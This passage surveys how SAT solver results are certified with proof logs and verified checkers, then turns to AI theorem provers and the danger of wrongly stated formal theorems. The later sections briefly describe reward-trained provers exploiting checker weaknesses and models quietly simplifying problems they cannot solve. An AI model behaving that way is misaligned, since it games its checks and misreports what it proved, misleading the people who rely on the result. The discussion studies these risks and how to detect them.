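Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) confirmed the warning in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* by fuzzing solvers from the 2007 and 2009 competitions. They wrote three generators of random formulas: one draws clauses of three literals at random, another arranges the variables in layers, and the third translates random circuits into clauses. Each produced 10,000 formulas, most of them easy, so that a solver could get through them in a few hours. If one solver answered "unsatisfiable" and another found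 an assignment that satisfied the formula, the first was wrong.

Brummayer and colleagues found faults in six of the 13 entries they tested from 2007, and five of these gave wrong answers. PicoSAT, which had come second in the industrial category, gave wrong answers only on formulas made from circuits. MiraXTv3, which runs several threads, could report the same formula as satisfiable in one run and unsatisfiable in the next. Of the 16 entries from 2009, three crashed or returned invalid assignments. None of the 16 gave a wrong answer, although the test would have missed an error if every solver had reported a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable.

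Several groups have instead proved the solver itself correct. Heule, Hunt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs* that verified solvers tend to be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. Developers also change the fast solvers so often that a correctness proof would be hard to keep up to date. Translation validation avoids the same problem with compilers by checking the output of each compilation.

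### A log of learned clauses

In 2003 two pairs of researchers published ways to check an answer of "unsatisfiable". L. Zhang and S. Malik used a resolution proof, which shows how each new clause follows from earlier ones. Such a proof is easy to check, but recording it slows the solver and takes a lot of memory. E. Goldberg and Y. Novikov listed the new clauses without their derivations, and most later formats do the same.

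A modern SAT solver already produces the clauses needed for a proof log. It guesses values for some variables and works out the consequences until some clause has only false literals. It then finds which guesses caused this and adds a learned clause that rules out that combination. To write the log, it only has to print each learned clause.

The checker confirms a learned clause with unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the remaining one has no value yet, it must be true. Setting it to true may make literals in other clauses false, which may force further values. The process stops when no more values are forced or when every literal in some clause is false, which is a conflict.

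To test a new clause C, the checker assumes that all of C's literals are false and runs unit propagation. If it reaches a conflict, no assignment can satisfy the formula and violate C, so C follows from the formula. This is called the reverse unit propagation (RUP) check. The last clause in a complete log is the empty clause, which has no literals. No assignment can satisfy it, so if it follows from the formula, the formula is unsatisfiable.

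Solvers read formulas from a text file in which numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each clause. With 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, the example becomes

```
p cnf 3 4
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 3 0
-1 -3 0
```

The first line announces three variables and four clauses. The clauses are numbered 1 to 4 in order, and a complete log for this formula needs only two more. In a format called LRAT, it looks like this:

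```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Read aloud, the first line is "Clause 5 is (a); to check it, use clauses 1 and 2." The second is "Clause 6 is empty; to check it, use clauses 5, 3 and 4." The first zero in each line ends the clause and the second ends the list of hints. The checker takes the hints in order:

| New clause | Hint | Values so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: (a) | 1: (a ∨ b) | a false, by assumption | b must be true |
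| 5: (a) | 2: (a ∨ ¬b) | a false, b true | conflict, so clause 5 follows |
| 6: empty | 5: (a) | none | a must be true |
| 6: empty | 3: (¬a ∨ c) | a true | c must be true |
| 6: empty | 4: (¬a ∨ ¬c) | a true, c true | conflict, so the formula is unsatisfiable |

A checker would reject a log that added the empty clause immediately, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Every original clause has two unassigned literals, so unit propagation cannot start. Clause 5 provides the intermediate step, like a lemma in an ordinary proof.

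### Steps that do not follow from the formula

Solvers also use some steps that the RUP check can't confirm, because the new clause doesn't follow from the formula. Mathematicians take a similar step when they write "without loss of generality". If a problem treats red and blue alike, one may assume that the first point is red. Some solutions violate this assumption, but if there is any solution, there is one that satisfies it. A proof of unsatisfiability only needs each step to preserve satisfiability, because then if the last formula is unsatisfiable, so was the first.

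The DRAT format, which Nathan Wetzler, Marijn Heule and Warren Hunt introduced in 2014, allows such steps under a condition called RAT ("resolution asymmetric tautology"). *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2017) defines this condition using a literal l in the new clause C, called the pivot. For every clause D in the formula that contains ¬l, the checker combines C with the other literals of D. If each resulting clause passes the RUP check, C may be added to the formula.

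This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but not C can be changed into one that satisfies both. Such an assignment makes every literal of C false, including l. Changing l to true satisfies C and can't falsify any clause that contains l. A clause D that contains ¬l loses a true literal, but it has another. The RUP check showed that the clause made up of C and the rest of D follows from the formula, and since every literal of C was false, some literal in the rest of D was true. Changing l doesn't affect that literal, so D is still satisfied.

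A solver can also use RAT steps to introduce abbreviations. To define a new variable z as "x and y", it first adds (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) with pivot z. No clause contains ¬z yet, so there is nothing to check. It then adds (¬z ∨ x) with pivot ¬z. Only the clause it just added contains z, and combining the two gives a clause with both x and ¬x, which is always true. The clause (¬z ∨ y) passes in the same way. None of the three follows from the original formula, which doesn't contain z.

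The D in DRAT stands for deletion. A solver learns millions of clauses and discards most of them, and the log records the deletions so that the checker can free its memory too. The checker doesn't have to verify deletions, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The worst result of a bad deletion is that a later step fails its check.

### Hints from an untrusted translator

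Each line of a DRAT proof contains only a clause, with no hints, because the format's designers wanted to make logging as easy as possible for solvers. The checker therefore has to find which clauses force a value, and a single check can involve thousands of them. Fast checkers keep elaborate indexes to avoid rereading the whole formula each time, but these indexes make the checker complicated and therefore harder to trust.

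LRAT removes the search for unit clauses by adding hints to the log. Each hint names the next clause to read, and the checker rejects the log if two or more of that clause's literals are not yet false. For a RAT step, the log also lists every clause that contains the negated pivot, with separate hints for each. The checker has to scan the whole formula to confirm that the list is complete, because one missing clause could make the step unsound.

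When Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced the LRAT format, they thought that writing hints would slow solvers down too much. Instead, they had DRAT-trim, a fast checker without a correctness proof, convert the solver's DRAT log to LRAT, and a verified checker then checked the result against the original formula. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because any LRAT log that passes the verified check proves the formula unsatisfiable, even if DRAT-trim made a mistake or the DRAT log was invalid.

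Cruz-Filipe and colleagues ran 225 translated logs, 250 gigabytes in all, through a verified checker written in ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp. The checker rejected 11 of them. A second verified checker, written in Coq, rejected seven of those 11 and ran out of time on the other four. Inspecting the smallest ones by hand confirmed that the translator had produced invalid LRAT logs.

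### Three verified checkers

The Coq checker is proved sound for every formula and every log, so errors in the solver, the translator or the program that passes the log to the checker can't cause a false acceptance.

Earlier verified checkers were too slow to use. Heule and colleagues report that DRAT-trim checked one log in about 1.5 seconds, while their first verified checker took about a week. That checker stored everything in lists, ignored deletions and had to search. They rewrote it in several stages, extending the correctness proof each time. The final version uses hints, clears deleted clauses from memory and stores values in an array for immediate lookup. It checked the same log in less than 3 seconds. On a 5.6-gigabyte log, the first version with hints took 89 minutes and the final version just over 4. DRAT-trim needed 20 minutes to add the hints.

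In the trial with 225 logs, the ACL2 checker accepted 212 and processed about 207 megabytes a minute. The Coq checker accepted 161 within its limit of 24 hours per log and processed about 3 megabytes a minute. Both check the same format, and most of the difference comes from data structures. Coq generated its checker's code from definitions suited to proofs, such as search trees instead of arrays.

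Lammich (2024), in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, used Isabelle to verify a checker that is faster than either earlier checker. By then the solver CaDiCaL could write hints itself, without a translator, and Lammich connected it directly to the checker, which read each line as CaDiCaL produced it. On 151 formulas from the 2022 competition, solving and checking together took about 10 percent longer than solving alone. On 66 of those formulas, the ACL2 checker took 14.5 hours and Lammich's took under 3.5 minutes.

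Lammich made his verified checker fast without weakening its theorem. He spent about 40 hours on unproved prototypes to find out which optimizations mattered, then about 200 hours on the verified version. The theorem starts from the bytes in the formula file, which no earlier checker's theorem did as far as he knew. This matters because a checker that loses a minus sign while reading the file could correctly check a log for the wrong formula. The theorem covers the checker down to its LLVM code. The trusted base still includes the compiler that translates this low-level code for the processor and a short C program that opens the files.

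A streamed proof log is never written to disk, so people who want to check the result later have to run the solver again or trust someone else's report.

### Checkers that accepted the wrong logs

In *Fuzzing and verifying RAT refutations with deletion information*, Forkel, Philipp and colleagues (2017) fuzzed the checkers themselves. They ran two DRAT checkers on the same logs and, when the results differed, used a verified checker to determine which was right.

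The DRAT checkers of the time also departed from the format's definition in the same way, which such a comparison would miss. They ignored instructions to delete a clause that currently forced the value of one of its literals, because their indexes were not designed to withdraw that value and everything that followed from it. *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking* (Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, 2018) explains that, as a result, checkers accepted some logs that were incorrect by the definition and rejected some that were correct. If a log deleted a clause and later relied on it, the checker could accept the log because it still had the clause. A RAT step in a correct log could also fail because of a clause that should have been deleted.

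A false result could not pass the check this way, because a checker that keeps a clause tests each later step against the larger formula, and any step that passes still preserves that formula's satisfiability. As with Chihani and colleagues' checker, acceptance shows that the result is correct but does not confirm the form of the proof.

To find out how often the two rules disagree, Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe built a checker that can follow either. They tested it on 44 logs that four solvers had written for 11 formulas. In more than half of the cases, the ordinary rule accepted a log that the written definition rejected. The two rules never disagreed on CaDiCaL's logs. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe conjecture that the other three solvers inherited the problem from a widely copied piece of logging code. Following the written definition added almost no time. The difference matters to a solver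 developer who wants to debug a log, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Two hundred terabytes, then two petabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to answer the old question of whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

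Writing the question as a formula is straightforward. Let the variable x₃ be true if 3 is red and false if it is blue, and likewise for the other numbers. The triple 3, 4, 5 then contributes two clauses:

(x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅).

The first rules out three blue numbers and the second three red ones. The formula for 7,825 has about 19,000 such clauses.

The colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 fits in less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number, and a short program can check it almost instantly. The log for 7,825 was about 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. They published a compressed file of 68 gigabytes from which others can regenerate the log.

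Before Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT, a verified checker in Coq had already confirmed most of Heule, Kullmann and Marek's proof. It could not handle the first stage, which simplified the formula with steps that only preserve satisfiability. The new Coq checker confirmed this stage in 8 minutes and 25 seconds, including about 15 seconds to check that the simplified formula at the end of the log was the one the solver had used. The ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds to check the steps, but at the time it did not compare the two formulas.

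Two years later Heule solved a similar problem, which asks how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours before some a, b and a + b must share a colour. The answer, called Schur number five, is 160. The log showing that 161 is impossible was about two petabytes long, ten times the size of the earlier one, and a verified checker accepted it. At the ACL2 trial's rate of 207 megabytes a minute, one processor would need about 18 years to read it. The check was practical because Heule had again split the problem into cases that many processors could check at the same time.

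### Checking on 3,072 cores

Splitting a problem into separate cases works well when an expert can choose the cases. For most formulas, it is faster to let many solvers work on the whole problem and share the clauses they learn. The steps of the proof are then spread across thousands of programs that rely on one another's clauses. In 2023, Dawn Michaelson and colleagues found a practical way to collect the relevant steps in one log. However, with 1,520 cores, assembling the log took about as long as solving the problem, and checking it took about twice as long. Dominik Schreiber's 2024 method checks each solver's steps while the solver runs, but leaves no log.

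Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, let each solver keep its own log and check all the logs in parallel. They call the format PalRUP. When a solver receives a clause from another, it writes an import line with the clause and its number. The check has three stages:

1. One checking program for each log confirms the learned clauses with hints and takes the imported clauses on trust for the moment.
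2. The programs send each imported clause to the program responsible for the log it came from.
3. That program confirms that its log really contains the clause, with the same number and the same literals.

The formula is unsatisfiable if all the programs accept and at least one log contains the empty clause.

Each clause's number identifies the solver that derived it. With four solvers, solver 2 uses only numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 4, such as 1,002 and 1,006. The numbers also prevent circular reasoning, because PalRUP requires every hint to have a smaller number than the clause it supports. Without this rule, one solver could derive clause X from an imported clause Y while another derived Y from an imported X. Each log would pass its own check, and each import would match a clause in the other log, but neither clause would have a proof. With the rule, one of the logs must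 fail, because X and Y can't each have a smaller number than the other.

Götz and colleagues tested the method on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition with up to 3,072 cores. At that scale, the solvers typically wrote about 5 gigabytes of log per second. The largest proof, for a formula with only 273 variables, was about two terabytes. Solving that formula took 258 seconds, and checking its proof took 127 seconds. Writing logs made the solvers 13 to 24 percent slower, depending on the number of cores. Using 3,072 cores instead of 768 did not increase the number of solved formulas, and Götz and colleagues could not tell whether the logging or the choice of problems was responsible.

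The three checking programs are short C programs that communicate only through files. Götz and colleagues proved on paper that the method is sound, but no one has yet formally verified the programs. For now, users of the largest solvers have to choose between speed and the stronger guarantee of a checker like Lammich's.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that by 2017 the competition's organizers required solvers to write DRAT logs. In the main track, where each solver runs on a single core, an answer of "unsatisfiable" now counts only if a checker accepts its log. Since 2023 the organizers have also allowed other formats, including one from the VeriPB project whose proofs use inequalities instead of clauses. The tracks for parallel solvers have generally not required logs. Lammich notes that, with one exception in 2023, the best solvers of recent years needed only RUP steps and deletions, not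 the RAT steps that DRAT also allows.

### From the question to the formula

A log proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula expresses the original question. The checker is given only the formula and the log, and the program that generated the clauses may have bugs.

Some of these encoding errors are more dangerous than others. A program for the Pythagorean problem that rounds square roots would treat 5, 5 and 7 as a triple, although 5² + 5² is 50 and 7² is 49. The formula would then forbid colourings that the question allows, so it might be unsatisfiable even though a good colouring exists, and the log would still be a valid proof of unsatisfiability. If the program instead left out some triples, the formula would allow too many colourings. An "unsatisfiable" result would still be correct, because adding the missing clauses could not make the formula satisfiable.

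To conclude from "unsatisfiable" that the original problem has no solution, one has to prove only that any solution would give a satisfying assignment. The converse matters less, because anyone can test a proposed solution against the original problem. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp proved the necessary direction for the Pythagorean triples problem in Coq. They stated the problem in terms of whole numbers, proved that any good colouring would satisfy the formula, and proved that the "without loss of generality" assumptions were legitimate.

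Proving this is harder when the formula looks less like the question. In the 1930s Esther Klein observed that any five points in the plane, with no three on a line, include four that form a convex quadrilateral. This led others to ask how many points guarantee an empty hexagon, a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. In 2003 Mark Overmars published a set of 29 points without an empty hexagon. Heule and Manfred Scheucher showed in 2024 that every set of 30 points contains one.

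Heule and Scheucher described sets of points by turns instead of coordinates, because a point has infinitely many possible positions. Each choice of three points has a variable that records whether the path from the first through the second to the third turns left or right. Thirty points need 4,060 of these variables. The turns determine which points form a convex hexagon and which points lie inside it, so the formula can use these variables and some auxiliary ones to describe a set without empty hexagons. The formula also allows some patterns of turns that don't correspond to any real set of points, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula is unsatisfiable even with them included.

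The encoding also relies on less obvious steps, such as assuming that the points come in a convenient order and using shortcuts to keep the number of clauses manageable. A mistake in any of these steps could exclude a real set of points, and checking the log would not reveal it.

Later in 2024 Bernardo Subercaseaux, Wojciech Nawrocki and colleagues, including Heule, verified the encoding in Lean. They used the standard mathematical definitions of points, convexity and empty hexagons, and proved that if 30 points with no three on a line had no empty hexagon, the formula would be satisfiable. The proof covers the change from coordinates to turns, the ordering of the points and the shortcuts. They also confirmed in Lean that Overmars's 29 points contain no empty hexagon, so 30 is the smallest number of points that guarantees one.

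The solver took 17,300 processor hours to find the proof of unsatisfiability. A separate verified checker, not Lean's kernel, checked the resulting logs, and the final theorem in Lean takes the formula's unsatisfiability as an axiom. The Kepler proof similarly joins results from HOL Light and Isabelle. Someone still has to check that the formula in the axiom is the one that the solver and the checker read. The team made this easier by writing the formula as a Lean program that also generates the solver's input file.

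## Language models as authors of proofs, and the problem of wrong statements, 2020–2026

A language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, can write a theorem's formal statement as well as its proof, whereas a SAT solver works on a formula it is given. A kernel checks that the proof is correct, but not that the statement means what people think it means. As models became better at finding proofs, wrong statements became one of the main risks of relying on a proof that a kernel has accepted.

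### Suggestions from a model, decisions from a kernel

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Polu and Sutskever introduced GPT-f, which combined a language model with the proof assistant Metamath. Metamath has a single rule, by which each step takes an earlier theorem and replaces its variables with expressions. A few hundred lines of code can check such proofs.

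To prove 3 + 2 = 5, GPT-f can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but B could be anything. The model has to suggest something useful, such as 4 + 1. This leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5, so the search continues with the first.

GPT-f suggests 32 steps for each goal, and the Metamath checker discards the invalid ones. A bad suggestion, like a faulty tactic, wastes time but can't lead to a wrong proof. GPT-f proved 56.22 percent of about 1,000 theorems that Polu and Sutskever had kept out of its training data, compared with 21.16 percent for the best earlier system. The Metamath community added some of GPT-f's new, short proofs to its main library.

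Polu and Sutskever saw that the proof checker could also supply training data. Every proof it accepts is a new correct example, so a model can keep learning from its own accepted proofs.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. If the task is to write an ordinary proof, a person or another model has to decide the reward, and either may accept a plausible argument that has a gap. Basing the reward on a kernel's check takes little computation, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a simple version of this method, in which the model writes a group of complete proofs for one statement, Lean checks them, and training compares each proof's reward with those of the rest of the group.

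The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how difficult the remaining goals are, and a search program uses both to choose what to try next. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with ten tactics in a row scores −10, and shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into several parts, only the longest branch counts toward the score.

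AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore had another language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which produced some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove some and disprove others, using about 80,000 processor-days in total. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but Hubert and colleagues point out that this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

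The translation into formal language must be accurate when people want the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. The two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

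A program that is rewarded for whatever passes will tend to find the checker's weaknesses, as it would with casting out nines. It can find weaknesses in the statement to be proved in the same way. AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs, and a badly stated problem often has a very short one.

### From contests to research

The Putnam Competition, a contest for university students in the United States and Canada, has 12 problems each year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the system Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 2025 problems in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

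*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a much harder collection, maintained by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. It has 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems and 2,923 research results that people have proved informally. On 100 statements that were not open problems, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6 percent when it had to answer in one go and 68 percent when it could use Lean while working. In another fixed set of 100 open problems, 17 have since been reclassified as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. Three of the 17 had already been solved before anyone added them.

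Lean also has a public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems. In November 2026 Axiom Prover was first with 264 solved problems. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had recently proved on paper. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and the conjecture says that such a set must be three-dimensional in a precise sense, even if its volume is zero. The Lean statement is very short:

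```
theorem wang_zahl_kakeya_dimH (hK : IsKakeya K) : dimH K = 3
```

Here `dimH` is the dimension. The kernel can confirm a proof of this line, but a reader has to look up the definition of `IsKakeya` to know what the line means. If someone had defined `IsKakeya` so that no set qualified, the theorem would still be true, and its proof would take a line or two.

People who wrote formal proofs by hand had a good chance of noticing a wrong statement, because they would become suspicious if a theorem they expected to take a year took only a few hours to prove. When a model writes the proof, nobody sees this warning sign unless they read what it wrote, and automatic proofs are attractive largely because nobody has to read them.

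### Collatz from zero

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody knows how to prove it. With `collatz` for one step, an obvious way to write the conjecture in Lean is

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, collatz^[k] n = 1
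```

This reads, "For every natural number n there is a number k such that k steps from n lead to 1." Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. Zero is even and half of it is 0, so the sequence from 0 never reaches 1. The formal statement is therefore false, and a short disproof using n = 0 would pass the kernel without resolving the real conjecture. Adding the condition n > 0 fixes the statement.

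In July 2025 someone claimed to have proved the conjecture in Lean and made this mistake. In Sweeney's thread *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (2025), on the Lean community's chat server, a reader noticed the missing condition within minutes. The file also didn't compile. After repairing its imports, readers found 32 errors, beginning with a step that relied on 2 being at most 3/2. Even without those errors the proof would have failed, because the missing condition made the statement false and a sound kernel can't accept a proof of a false statement. A disproof of the misstated conjecture would have been more dangerous, because it could have been valid.

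Subtraction and division cause similar trouble. In Lean every function must return a value for every input of the right type. The natural numbers have no −1, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0 there, and 1/0 is also 0. These conventions save users from having to prove at every step that a subtraction or division makes sense, and they don't make Lean's logic inconsistent. But they can change what a statement means:

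| Convention | Statement with the usual meaning | The same statement in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The natural numbers include 0 | Every n reaches 1 (Collatz) | False for n = 0 |
| 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers | No positive x and y satisfy x² − 2y² = 0 | False for x = y = 1, because 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 1/0 = 0 | No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 | False for x = 0 |

The statement in the second row normally means that the square root of 2 is irrational, which the ancient Greeks could prove. Its opposite, that suitable x and y exist, is trivial to prove in Lean if x and y are natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* gives a simpler example, which asks what 1/2 × 2 equals. The answer is 1 if the numbers are fractions and 0 if they are natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. If the question doesn't specify the type, a solver can choose it through the answer.

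### How statements go wrong

Omitting a hypothesis, such as one that excludes zero, often makes a statement false. Contradictory hypotheses make it vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. An early definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 5. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. The definition required these to be odd too, so no polynomial satisfied it, and one could have proved anything about all such polynomials, for example that each has a million roots.

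A few examples can also still satisfy a wrong definition, which makes the error harder to notice. A group is, roughly, a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. It has polynomial growth if at most C × n^d positions are within n moves of the start, for some constants C and d. The first version of the definition in *Formal Conjectures* required this for n = 0 as well. With no moves there is still one position, the start, but C × 0^d is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore forced d to be 0, which limits the number of positions to C, so only finite groups met it. Under this definition, Mikhail Gromov's deep 1981 theorem about the structure of groups with polynomial growth would have been a trivial statement about finite groups.

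One Erdős problem is to determine whether a ratio f(n)/n can become as large as one likes. A misplaced bracket in the formal version changed the question to whether the ratio ever equals infinity, which a ratio of two whole numbers never does.

Sometimes the formal statement is sensible but easier than the original problem. A contest problem about all real numbers may become a theorem about only the nonnegative ones, or the statement may include the answer that contestants have to find. A model that does the translation may also simplify a problem it can't solve. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls it a "particularly insidious bug" when a model rewrites a question to make it easier without proving that the two versions are equivalent.

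Finally, a statement may be displayed misleadingly. Lean looks up the meaning of "+" in a definition that it normally doesn't show. If a file replaces this definition for natural numbers with one that adds an extra 1, then "2 + 2 = 5" is a true theorem, but on the screen it looks like a false one about ordinary addition. The kernel uses the full definition, so it is correct to accept the proof. Wiedijk called this kind of fault Pollack-inconsistency, after Robert Pollack. Wiedijk proposed that a proof assistant should always be able to read back a formula it has printed and get the same formula, and showed that many systems failed this test. *Formal Conjectures* guards against altered definitions with tools such as Comparator, which check a submitted proof against the original statement.

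### An easier version of Erdős Problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On November 30, 2025, news spread that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Problem 124 in Lean without help. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone went "crazy".

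The problem concerns sums of powers. Choose some different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list all their powers:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once. The number 1 appears three times in the list because it is the zeroth power of each of the three numbers.

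With the 1s included, the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If a list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. This works because if the earlier entries can make every number up to their sum S, adding an entry no larger than S + 1 extends the range without leaving a gap. The list of powers meets the criterion. For any entry x and each d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all these powers together come to at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than their sum.

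Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question in 1996. They left out the 1s, and sometimes further small powers, and required that the chosen numbers have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so it can't produce 1, 2, 5 or 6, and Brown's criterion no longer applies. Bloom explained in the thread that Aristotle had solved the easier version, which Erdős had published in two collections in 1997, and that the proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, though he called this speculation.

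The hypothesis that made the difference was missing from Erdős's own wording, so the mistake did not come from the formal translation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, as saying he believed the formal statement was faithful to the text on the website, and even slightly stronger. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the first formal version contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Mindplex also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that nobody had noticed the missing hypothesis until Aristotle found a proof within hours.

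Bloom thought the easy version was about as hard as a contest problem and that probably nobody had seriously tried to solve it. The kernel had checked the proof correctly, but reports that an AI system had solved a problem open for 30 years misled people about what the system had proved.

A few weeks later, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a formal proof for Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help. But *Formal Conjectures* lists the original wording as a mathematical error in the source, so someone first had to decide which question to ask.

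### How common the errors are

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 wrong statements. In 140 of them the translator had misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and other objects, and nine from its syntax. In 23 cases the source relied on a convention that experts would know, and in 16 the source itself was wrong. These figures show which errors are typical but not how many remain.

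An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that did not match their sources, a figure that *Formal Conjectures* treats as a lower limit. Seven had changed slightly without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a model credit it had not earned. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection, but they had missed these errors.

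The older benchmark miniF2F was less accurate. It consists of 488 contest problems, each stated in ordinary language and in Lean, and many groups have used it to compare their systems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. Many of the Lean versions were easier, and 16 problems were impossible to prove. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements.

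Ospanov and colleagues also tested AI systems that start from a problem's ordinary wording, as a contestant does. One model translated the problem and another tried to prove the translated statement. The best translator and the prover together solved 34.8 percent of the problems, compared with the roughly 69 percent expected from their published scores of about 97 percent and 70.8 percent. With a stronger prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 percent of the test problems, but only 49.2 percent counted once Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for greatly simplified statements. On their corrected version of the benchmark, the same pair scored 69.7 percent.

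### Testing whether a statement is faithful

The published score of 97 percent for translation came from a method called back-translation. One model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language and another judges whether the result matches the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues compared this automatic judge with people who could read Lean. For two translators, the share of test problems with an acceptable translation was as follows:

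| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the AI judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

When the translator had one attempt at each problem, the judge was stricter than people. With 128 attempts, the judge accepted a translation for nearly every problem, although people accepted few more than before. This is probably because more attempts give the translator more chances to produce something the judge wrongly accepts, just as trying more random factors gives more chances of wrongly passing the remainder check.

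Another test is to have two people or models formalize a problem independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one version of the Collatz conjecture includes 0 and the other doesn't, the proof will get stuck at n = 0 and reveal the mistake. The test won't catch a mistake that both versions share. Logic also treats any two true statements as equivalent, so once Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved in Lean, one can prove that it is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The test is therefore informative only if the proof transforms one statement into the other, instead of proving each separately. AI provers have rarely been able to prove or disprove that two software specifications are equivalent.

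Definitions are easier to test because people usually know some examples. The integers, with steps of 1 in either direction, form a group with polynomial growth, since n steps reach only 2n + 1 numbers. Anyone who had tried to prove this from the faulty definition would have found the error at n = 0. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are such tests or basic facts, and its maintainers have proved about 98 percent of them. They also run AlphaProof on the open problems to look for proofs and disproofs. Most of the successes reveal a wrong statement rather than new mathematics, and the maintainers inspect each one by hand. This method finds only errors that make a problem easy enough for AlphaProof to settle. Epoch AI, a research organization, has a similar benchmark of open problems in which a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a model can settle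 a wrongly stated conjecture there too.

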